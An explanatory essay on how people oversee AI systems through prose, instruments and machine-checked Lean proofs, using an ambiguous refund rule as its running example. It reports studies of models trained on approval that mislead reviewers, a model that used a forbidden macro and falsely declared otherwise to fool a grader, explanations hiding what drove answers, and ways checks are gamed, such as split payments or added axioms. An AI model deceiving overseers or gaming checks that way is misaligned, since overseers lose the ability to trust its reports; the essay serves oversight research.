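# Whether Human Oversight of AI Must Pass Through Natural Language

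## What an overseer does, and where language enters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by people who can change what it does or undo what it has done. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. In practice, someone gives the system an instruction in English or another natural language, and much of the oversight that follows consists of reading a report, an explanation or a summary of what happened.

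Oversight need not take that form. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the speedometer as a simple example of an oversight instrument. A driver can keep a car under the speed limit by glancing at it, without reading or hearing a sentence. Article 14 also requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but leaves their form to the designer. This raises the question of how much of an overseer's work could be done through instruments, and what the overseer would lose by working that way.

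Definitions of oversight differ mainly in breadth. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as supervision by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. Manheim and Homewood use a narrower definition, in which control prevents failures before or during operation, while oversight mostly detects and repairs them afterwards, or sets policy. By their definition, a manager who approves each refund before the money leaves is exercising control, while one who audits last week's refunds is exercising oversight. Both managers need evidence of what the system is doing and must judge it, so the broad definition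 is more useful for a question about interfaces. Here, the overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct what an AI system does.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. An interface mainly affects the overseer's knowledge, so a good one is not enough by itself. If the stop button is broken, for example, a clearer display does not help the overseer stop the system.

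### The chain from aim to decision

With older software a person picks an operation, such as deleting a word. With an AI system, as Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment*, the person describes an outcome and the system works out how to reach it. The person then has to assess a result without having chosen the steps that led there. Oversight of such a system forms a chain with four links:

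1. Someone states what the system should achieve and what it must not do.
2. The system acts.
3. Evidence of the action reaches the overseer through an interface, which may be a paragraph, a chart, a test result or the verdict of a proof checker.
4. The overseer accepts, rejects or corrects the action, and a correction starts the chain again.

Terry and colleagues build on two gaps that the design researcher Donald Norman described for computer systems. The first is between what people want and what they manage to tell the machine, and the second is between the machine's state and what people understand of it. An interface for oversight addresses the second gap. It can't correct a badly stated aim, but it could perhaps make the mistake visible.

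An overseer can have different roles in an AI system's work. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use "gate" for a person whose approval the process needs, and "switch" for a person who can step in but whose silence lets the process run. AI companies offer both arrangements. In the products described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, and can also approve a whole plan before the agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps) begins. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) sort the oversight of agents into auditing after the event, monitoring in real time, and steering. The overseer's evidence depends on the role. Someone approving a plan sees what the agent is about to do, while an auditor works from a trace, the record of the steps that the agent took.

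### One rule, two refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, and its policy contains the rule "no refund may exceed the amount paid". A customer pays $100 for an order. The agent refunds $60 when the customer complains about a scratch, and another $60 a week later when the customer complains about late delivery. Did the agent break the rule?

That depends on what "refund" means. If it means a single payment, the agent complied twice, since $60 is less than $100. If it means all the money that the shop returns on an order, the agent broke the rule, since the total is $120. Write *P* for the amount paid and *r*₁, *r*₂, … for the refunds on one order. The two readings are then:

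- each payment: *r*ᵢ ≤ *P* for every *i*
- the total: *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … ≤ *P*

Refunds that stay within the limit on the total always stay within the limit on each payment, but several refunds can each stay within the payment limit and together exceed the limit on the total. The two limits are equivalent for an order with only one refund, so the shop could run for months without anyone noticing that its policy has two meanings.

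Ken Adams, who writes about contract language, calls this kind of problem "ambiguity of the part versus the whole" in Adams Drafting's *“Mr. and Mrs. Smith” Gets into Ambiguity*. The reader cannot tell whether the text concerns one member of a group or the entire group. Linguists draw a closely related distinction for plurals. When several people "record a song", *Plurals* (2014) calls the reading distributive if each person records one and collective if they record one together. This kind of ambiguity is dangerous in practice because readers may not notice it. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* notes that an ambiguous document can lead two programmers to write incompatible code, each confident of having programmed the correct behaviour.

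Most people would guess the shop meant the total, and at least one payment company has built that reading into its software. Stripe's *Create a refund* allows several partial refunds on a charge but returns an error when a request exceeds the amount left. The agent's second $60 refund would fail there because only $40 was left. But if the agent paid the second refund as store credit, a check on the card payment would not catch the excess.

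*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three purchases of $90 in one day. A check on one purchase at a time passes all three, however accurate it is, because no single purchase determines the day's total of $270. That policy at least states both limits, while the shop's one-sentence rule leaves the reader to guess which limit applies.

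### Four places for language

Natural language can be used in this chain to state the aim, present the evidence, explain it and record the decision. Removing it from one of these steps does not change the others.

The first step is to set the aim. The shop stated its rule in prose, meaning natural language for people to read rather than a notation with fixed formal rules. It could have used an inequality instead, but somebody would still have had to decide which inequality expresses the policy. That decision is a translation step, a point where content passes between natural language and another form and meaning can be lost. If the choice is wrong, every later step may correctly apply the wrong rule. The law also requires some prose at this stage. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that its deployers, the organisations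 that use it, can understand.

Evidence can do without sentences more easily. The agent might report, "I issued two refunds, each within the amount paid." That is true on one reading, and a hurried manager might approve it. A ledger with two rows of $60 under an order of $100 presents the same events and makes the total easier to find. Gaube and colleagues separate three conditions: the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The agent's sentence leaves out the total. The ledger supplies the numbers, but the manager still has to add them and notice that the refunds exceed the order. The ledger also has column headings, and if one of them reads "refund", a little of the earlier ambiguity returns. In a pipeline of several agents, the losses of information can accumulate. Kurady and colleagues use the term "context collapse" for a series of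 hand-offs in which each agent accurately summarises what it received, but the record drifts steadily further from the original case.

The evidence can show the manager that $120 went out without explaining why the agent paid the second $60. A manager who wants the total under $100 can reject the payment on the figures alone, but deciding whether to let the agent handle next week's complaints is harder without knowing the reason. Many agents also produce text as they work, but that text becomes part of oversight only when a person reads it or a program examines it.

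The last step is to record the decision. A click on "reject" leaves a usable record without any prose, but it doesn't capture the reasons. The template for oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose includes recording the rationale, for accountability and audit. A reason can also become a new statement of the aim, as when the manager writes "the limit applies to the whole order", and someone or something must then interpret it.

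"Oversight without language" can therefore mean several things. For example, when a manager compares a bar chart with a policy written in English, only the evidence is free of prose.

### Reading and checking

Interfaces also differ in whether a person or a program compares the action with the rule. A person given a summary, a chart or a trace has to make the comparison themselves, while a test suite or a proof checker makes it for them and may report only a pass or a fail.

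A bare verdict gives the overseer much less to read, but the overseer must still judge whether the program checks the right thing and whether it works. If the shop's program compares each payment with $100, it returns "pass" for both refunds, and the manager can't tell from "pass" which inequality the program applied. This arrangement fits what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on how it behaves. That person judges whether the limits are adequate, while someone reviewing individual refunds judges whether each one is acceptable.

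The division is not perfectly clean. A failed test can print the amounts that made it fail, and a person who knows the notation can read a formal rule that a machine also checks. A language model could also read the agent's prose and return a verdict, which would depend on that prose even though the manager would read none of it.

### Error, manipulation and comprehension

Three measures allow a comparison between interfaces as different as a paragraph and a proof: the error rate, manipulability and comprehension.

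The error rate has two parts. The false acceptance rate, P(accept | wrong), is the probability of approving something that is wrong, and the false rejection rate, P(reject | right), is the probability of refusing something that is right. Both depend on a standard for what counts as wrong, which in the refund case is what the shop meant. A program that applies the wrong inequality therefore produces false acceptances even if it runs without error.

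It takes both rates to judge an interface, because an overseer can lower one by raising the other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from sound output, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI system, counting how often they accept correct and incorrect advice after first disagreeing with it. The standard formula for sensitivity, with acceptance as the response, is

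*d*′ = *z*(P(accept | right)) − *z*(P(accept | wrong)),

where *z* converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 refunds, of which 20 break the policy. If the manager approves 5 of the 20 and rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones, the false acceptance rate is 25% and the false rejection rate is 5%, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.3. An interface could make the manager stricter but no better at telling sound refunds from bad ones. Both rates could then settle at about 12%, with the manager approving two or three bad refunds instead of 5 but rejecting about 120 sound ones instead of 49.

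Manipulability is how far the overseen system can influence the overseer's verdict. An error rate measured on ordinary work may be a poor guide to it, particularly if training rewarded the system for winning approval. The system may choose the words of its report or select what the overseer sees. It may also alter the action to suit the check. If a program checks each payment separately, for example, an agent can refund $120 on a $100 order by splitting the sum into two payments. One way to measure manipulability is to compare the false acceptance rate on ordinary work with the rate on work that the system has adapted to get approval. Outsiders can exploit the same weaknesses. In a support task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer claims in a ticket comment that a staff member already agreed to a full refund, and the agent has to write a status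 update without confirming the claim. An overseer who reads only the update relies on the agent not to have accepted the customer's claim.

Comprehension is what the overseer can predict or explain afterwards. Terry and colleagues distinguish it from verification, since a person can verify that an output meets the user's aim without understanding the output. We could test the refund manager's comprehension by asking what the agent will do if the same customer requests another $30, and why it paid the second $60. A manager who has seen only the word "fail" knows that something is wrong but may be unable to answer either question. Complete understanding would be too much to ask, and Sterz and colleagues require only that overseers know enough to achieve their objectives. How much is enough depends on whether the overseer has to stop one payment or decide the agent's future.

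### Five alternatives to prose

Prose also has failings as an interface, and five alternatives could replace it for some tasks. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in which a small program, the proof checker, has tested every step against the rules of a logic. A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, like the two inequalities above. An executable test runs the system on chosen inputs, such as an order with two refunds of $60, and reports pass or fail. Visual displays, such as charts, diagrams and recordings, let the overseer see what happened without reading about it. An argument map is a diagram of claims, their supporting evidence and the objections to them. The refund rule will appear in each of these notations, and each time someone must first decide whether the limit applies to a single payment or to the whole order.

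## How well prose serves the overseer

Overseers work with several kinds of prose. Developers write rules of conduct for a model in ordinary language, and companies that deploy the model add instructions, such as a refund policy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and explain their answers on request. Agents also report on the work they have finished. In a newer method, a second model translates the numbers inside the first into words, so that a person can read something about what the first model is computing.

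People write the rules, but the AI system being overseen usually writes most of the other text used in oversight, so overseers learn about the system's work in the system's own words. The baseline for judging any alternative to prose is how well overseers cope with this.

### How developers read an agent's work

Field evidence on this is still thin. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs, most of them several times a week or daily. The developers configured the agent before giving it a task, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. The developers found the agent's code hard to review, and to save effort they used shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers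 did, and all were fairly experienced users. The interviews therefore show that even experienced users take such shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are.

One shortcut the same developers took was to treat an agent's written plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If the refund agent proposes to "refund the customer within policy" and the manager approves, the manager has in effect approved the second $60 as well, without knowing which of the two limits the agent will apply.

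Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They review research that found users mistake a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. A system can easily produce both, whether or not the content is right.

### Persuasion in the open and by stealth

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions through text alone. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues,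 were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false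 and the participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

This suggests that limiting the length of an agent's reports would be an easy defence. But a short report may leave out the one fact that the manager needs, and participants who talked to the restricted system rated their learning about 12 points lower. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot is a poor guide to what they gained from the longer messages, though, because it was linked to false claims as strongly as to true ones.

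These participants were giving opinions on policy, with no right answer and no ledger to check, so the experiments measure influence rather than false acceptance. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up a median of ten months later. This matters for elections, but it helps little in the refund case, where the manager approves the payment within minutes of reading the request.

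Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21. Chatbots can't force people into open debates, so Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the effects measured in studies have not appeared outside them.

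But unlike a voter, an overseer who has to approve a request reads the system's case for it as part of the job, so the open conversation is arguably the closer comparison. The covert result is more reassuring about the danger that an agent's routine reports might gradually change a manager's idea of a reasonable refund, but it covers only one policy issue over two months.

### Training on approval

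A system can become persuasive without anyone asking it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs the second model scores highly. If the judges sometimes approve answers that are wrong but convincing, training rewards those answers too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers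 compared the reviewers' verdicts on the same questions before and after the model's training:

| Task and source of the training signal | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

On the programming task, false acceptance rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models barely improved at either task. The rise comes from comparing a model's output before and after it adapted to human approval, so it measures manipulability fairly directly. If the refund manager's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65%, the manager would approve 13 of the 20 refunds that break the policy instead of about 8.

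The reviewers' comments indicated that, on the reading task, the trained model invented evidence or picked only what suited its answer, and built arguments that were consistent but untrue. They also indicated that its code on the programming task was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, so the problem is not confined to prose.

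The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. The same pressure appears in a newer system, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model was told to finish a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. A translation of its internal activity described that line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader. This single episode involved no human reviewer, so it gives no basis for updating the false acceptance rates, but it suggests that a system can learn to write for the grader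 without saying so.

### Explanations and causes

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, as an arithmetic problem from the same work on Claude models illustrates. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translated activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on that figure. A different technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported the same conclusion. A reader of the reply would naturally but wrongly suppose that the tool had produced 491.

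In another test, a user asked for a random odd number while the system's instructions contained a scoring formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then altered the model's internal state so that "reward" became "penalty", and odd answers became much more common. This is good evidence that the formula drove the choice, although the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

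These are selected cases, so they don't show how often written explanations go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite other work in which agents' reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, or their reports concealed failures. The written record may also become less complete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, expects models to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

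Suppose the manager asks why the agent paid the second $60, and the agent answers that the delivery was late. The manager would do better to treat this answer as a hypothesis than as testimony. Running the same request again without the late delivery would show whether the payment depended on it. Prose is an easy way to get a hypothesis, but the agent's confidence in stating it is not evidence that it is true.

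### Translating a model's internal activity

If a model's own account may leave things out, an overseer might prefer an account that the model did not write. This is the purpose of the natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed and used in the cases above. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Write *h* for one such list. A first component, the verbaliser, turns *h* into a description *z* in ordinary words. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average of

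‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original numbers and the reconstruction *R*(*z*). If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must carry information about *h*. The researchers' trained versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both components on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

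The translations have helped researchers find causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translations kept referring to the foreign language well before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another test, the model was completing a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, changed the related words to match, turned the edited text back into numbers and fed the difference into the model. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

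The main weakness of the descriptions is their substantial rate of false statements, which further training did not reduce. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text was more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text that the model was reading. An overseer would most like to have claims about what the model believes or intends, and there is no transcript to compare those with. The best available check is indirect. Descriptions mentioned being tested more often when the model was in a test than when it was doing real work, and less often after the researchers made the test more realistic.

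Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly because written reasoning may come to reveal less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the translations to generate hypotheses, which other methods can then test. If a translation mentioned an angry customer just before the second payment, the refund manager would have a lead worth following. If it also mentioned an order total, the manager should still check the figure in the ledger.

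### What a question can settle

Despite these faults, prose is hard to replace. A manager needs no training in a notation to read a report, though judging it may take expertise. The manager can also read about a refund, a leaked address or a rude reply without needing a different tool for each. Prose can also express concerns that nobody has prepared for. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions an overseer would like to ask about a model, such as whether it has an objective that it would deny if asked, or whether it treats users differently once it has guessed something about who they are. Most such questions have no standard test or formula. Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant to turn each one into a criterion that data can test, and then produce the data, but someone would still begin by asking the question in ordinary words.

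The same flexibility lets people write rules that don't settle the cases they govern. In the arithmetic problem with the rigged tool, the model's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, and also told the model to report results accurately. A reader could argue either way about whether accuracy required the model to mention the 492. The word "refund" leaves a similar gap in the refund policy.

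The agent could resolve this through conversation by asking, before it makes the second payment, "I have already refunded $60 on this $100 order. May I refund another $60?" A manager who replies "No, $40 at most" has chosen the limit on the total, *r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ *P*, without seeing an inequality or knowing that the policy had two readings. Asking whether "refund" means a single payment or everything returned on an order would get the same result, but only someone who had already noticed the ambiguity would think to ask that. A question about a concrete case can expose a misunderstanding that neither side suspected. It can also lead to further questions, such as whether store credit counts towards the $40.

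The remedy depends on somebody asking at the right moment. If the agent asks before every payment, the manager will soon approve without reading, and if it asks only when it is unsure, it will stay silent whenever it is confident in the wrong interpretation. The manager may not push back much either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little chance of changing its mind. Its arguments also persuaded them more. A manager responsible for the shop's money has a stronger reason to object than someone chatting about exercise, so the effect may be smaller at work.

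Someone must also write the manager's answer into the policy. If "No, $40 at most" stays in a chat window, the next agent to handle a complaint will find the old sentence, which can still be read two ways.

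## Machine-checked proofs

Once someone has written the shop's limit as an inequality, a computer can check an argument about it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) notes that people could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but it has so many steps that they generally use a proof assistant, software for writing and checking such proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Others include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq).

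Machine-checked proofs appeal to overseers because an AI system can write a proof of any length and a small program can then check whether it is valid.

### What the kernel checks

A Lean file contains definitions, formal statements and proofs. A definition fixes what a symbol means, a formal statement makes a claim in those terms, and a proof gives the reason that the claim holds. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the smallest example possible:

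`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The rule applies only if the two sides come to the same thing, which depends on the definitions. Write *S*(*m*) for the number after *m*. Lean defines addition by two equations, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + *S*(*m*) = *S*(*n* + *m*), so

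1 + 1 = 1 + *S*(0) = *S*(1 + 0) = *S*(1) = 2.

Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, carries out this calculation, gets the same number on both sides and accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would reject `rfl`.

The refund policy gives a slightly more useful theorem, that the limit on the total implies the limit on each payment. For two refunds, Lean can check this from three lines:

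```
theorem each_within_limit (r₁ r₂ P : Nat)
    (h : r₁ + r₂ ≤ P) : r₁ ≤ P :=
  Nat.le_trans (Nat.le_add_right r₁ r₂) h
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two refunds and a price, all natural numbers (in cents, say). The second line contains the assumption *h*, that the refunds together do not exceed the price, and the conclusion, that the first refund alone does not exceed it. The third line is the proof, which uses two facts from Lean's library. The first, `Nat.le_add_right`, is that adding to a natural number never makes it smaller, so *r*₁ ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂. The second, `Nat.le_trans`, is that two inequalities sharing a middle term can be joined, so *r*₁ ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ *P* together give *r*₁ ≤ *P*.

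The kernel checks that each fact applies to these particular quantities, that the middle terms match, and that the result is the conclusion on the second line. Programmers will recognise this as type checking. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean, notes that a theorem looks like a function, with its statement in place of the return type. In Lean, a theorem effectively is a function. `Nat.le_trans` takes two proofs and returns a third, and the kernel checks that every such function receives the type of input it requires.

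A person who trusts the kernel can skip the third line. It could be a thousand lines long, or come from a program that nobody trusts, and the theorem would be just as secure. The person still has to read the first two lines and know what the symbols mean, including `Nat`, which rules out negative amounts. Suppose the shop recorded the recovery of a mistaken refund as a negative amount. Entries of $120 and −$60 on a $100 order would total $60, within the limit, although the first entry alone exceeded it. If amounts can be negative, the theorem is false and the proof above fails.

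This theorem does not prevent an overpayment. Preventing one requires a proof about the software that pays refunds. Suppose that software keeps a running total *T* for each order, starting at 0, and pays a new refund *r* only if *T* + *r* ≤ *P*. Then *T* never exceeds *P*. It starts within the limit, since 0 ≤ *P*, and no request can push it over. The software either refuses the request and leaves *T* unchanged, or pays it and raises the total to *T* + *r*, which it has already checked is at most *P*. This holds for every possible sequence of requests, including those nobody would think to test, and whatever the agent writes to justify them. But the proof covers only the payment software as defined in Lean, so it would not apply to store credit issued through another program.

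Most people write proofs using tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or assemble one, instead of the bare form shown above. A part of Lean much larger than the kernel then turns the result into the form that the kernel checks. A mistake in that part should do no harm, because the kernel ought to reject a bad proof wherever it came from.

Proofs in Lean also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones. The first treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a choice of an element from anything that is not empty. The third makes related objects equal once someone has grouped them together. If these axioms and the rules of the logic contradicted each other, a perfect kernel would not help. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall earlier results that Lean's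 logic is free of contradiction exactly if the same is true of standard set theory with an added assumption, that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers. They also prove that if either system can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, so can the other. Lean's logic is therefore about as safe as a set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades without finding a contradiction.

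### Thirteen million lines

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI generated its 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Hales. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Looking at every line of the Fermat proof, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take a person about 450 days.

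An overseer who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip nearly all of that. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, gives the final statement. For natural numbers *n* ≥ 3 and *a*, *b*, *c* > 0,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

The kernel tests every step against the same fixed rules, so the ten-millionth step needs no more judgement than the first. The result doesn't depend on who wrote a step or how confident they were. Making more claims seemed to help the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuade people, but each extra claim in a formal proof is another one the kernel can reject.

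Asher also compared parts of the code with the papers it draws on, using one AI agent to report differences and a second to challenge the report. The proof follows the classical strategy, but some intermediate results are narrower than in the papers or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error. The differences matter to a historian who wants to know whether Lean has checked the published argument, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

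A long proof can still take a lot of computing power to check. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, describes what happened when Anthropic asked him to look at the code. He tried to compile the files in a sandbox, an isolated area where a program can't damage the rest of the computer, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code then compiled.

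Buzzard could check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, but he needed a computer that few people own, and it came from the company whose work he was checking. That is a small worry in this case, because anyone who rents a similar computer can repeat the check, but an overseer with a smaller budget might have to trust someone else's result.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

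Buzzard wrote the post after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. He argues that "checked in Lean" carries real information, but that people should ask four questions before relying on it, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
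4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard adds that, for many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet gone through all four questions, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. The first question needs a person who understands both versions of the claim, but software can do most of the work on the other three.

A Lean file compiles if Lean processes it and everything it depends on without an error, and the result depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files of a website that AI models write. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release, although their theorems were still true. In the terms used for other interfaces, this is a false rejection. A failure to compile shows only that this text failed in this version of Lean, so an overseer should not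 take it as evidence that the claim is false.

Compiling a stranger's proof also runs their code. Tactics can do anything other code can, including damage the computer, so Buzzard used a sandbox. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that no meaningful check is possible on a system once hostile code has compromised it.

The third question is partly about axioms. When Lean accepts a proof, its editor shows blue ticks beside the theorem, even if somebody has added a new axiom or the proof relies on an earlier result whose author left a gap and marked it with the placeholder `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers and describes the simplest way to exploit an added axiom. If the surrounding files contain an axiom that asserts *P*, a prover can "prove"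 *P* by citing it.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A list with only the three standard axioms is safe, while `sorryAx` indicates a gap in the proof, and any other axiom needs an explanation. Rute (2025) allows that someone might reasonably assume an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but thinks that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

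Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The security company produced a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue ticks beside it. The proof exploited a fault in how Lean cuts pieces out of text, which the company found while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. The fault was not in the kernel, and an extra entry in the list of axioms reveals the exploit. According to Asher, the Anthropic proof uses only the standard axioms.

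How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It places "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious group. An overseer who has not reviewed the code can't tell which kind it is, so this classification doesn't accuse any particular model of trying to mislead.

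For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a challenge file with the formal statement and `sorry` in place of the proof. In the refund case, an engineer might write that the total refunded on an order never exceeds its price. The AI system then submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and checks that its statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses, so the system can't pass by replacing the limit on the total with a limit on each payment. Comparator also rejects axioms that the overseer has not permitted. Finally, it exports the proof to a plain format and gives it to one or more kernels outside the sandbox. In its strictest mode, it uses several independently written kernels.

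Even then, the check is reliable only if the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, comparator works correctly, and no false proof passes all the kernels. The trusted person must also have written the right challenge.

### How checkers failed

Buzzard's fourth question would have seemed overcautious a few years ago. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries briefly spiked in Lean and other proof assistants.

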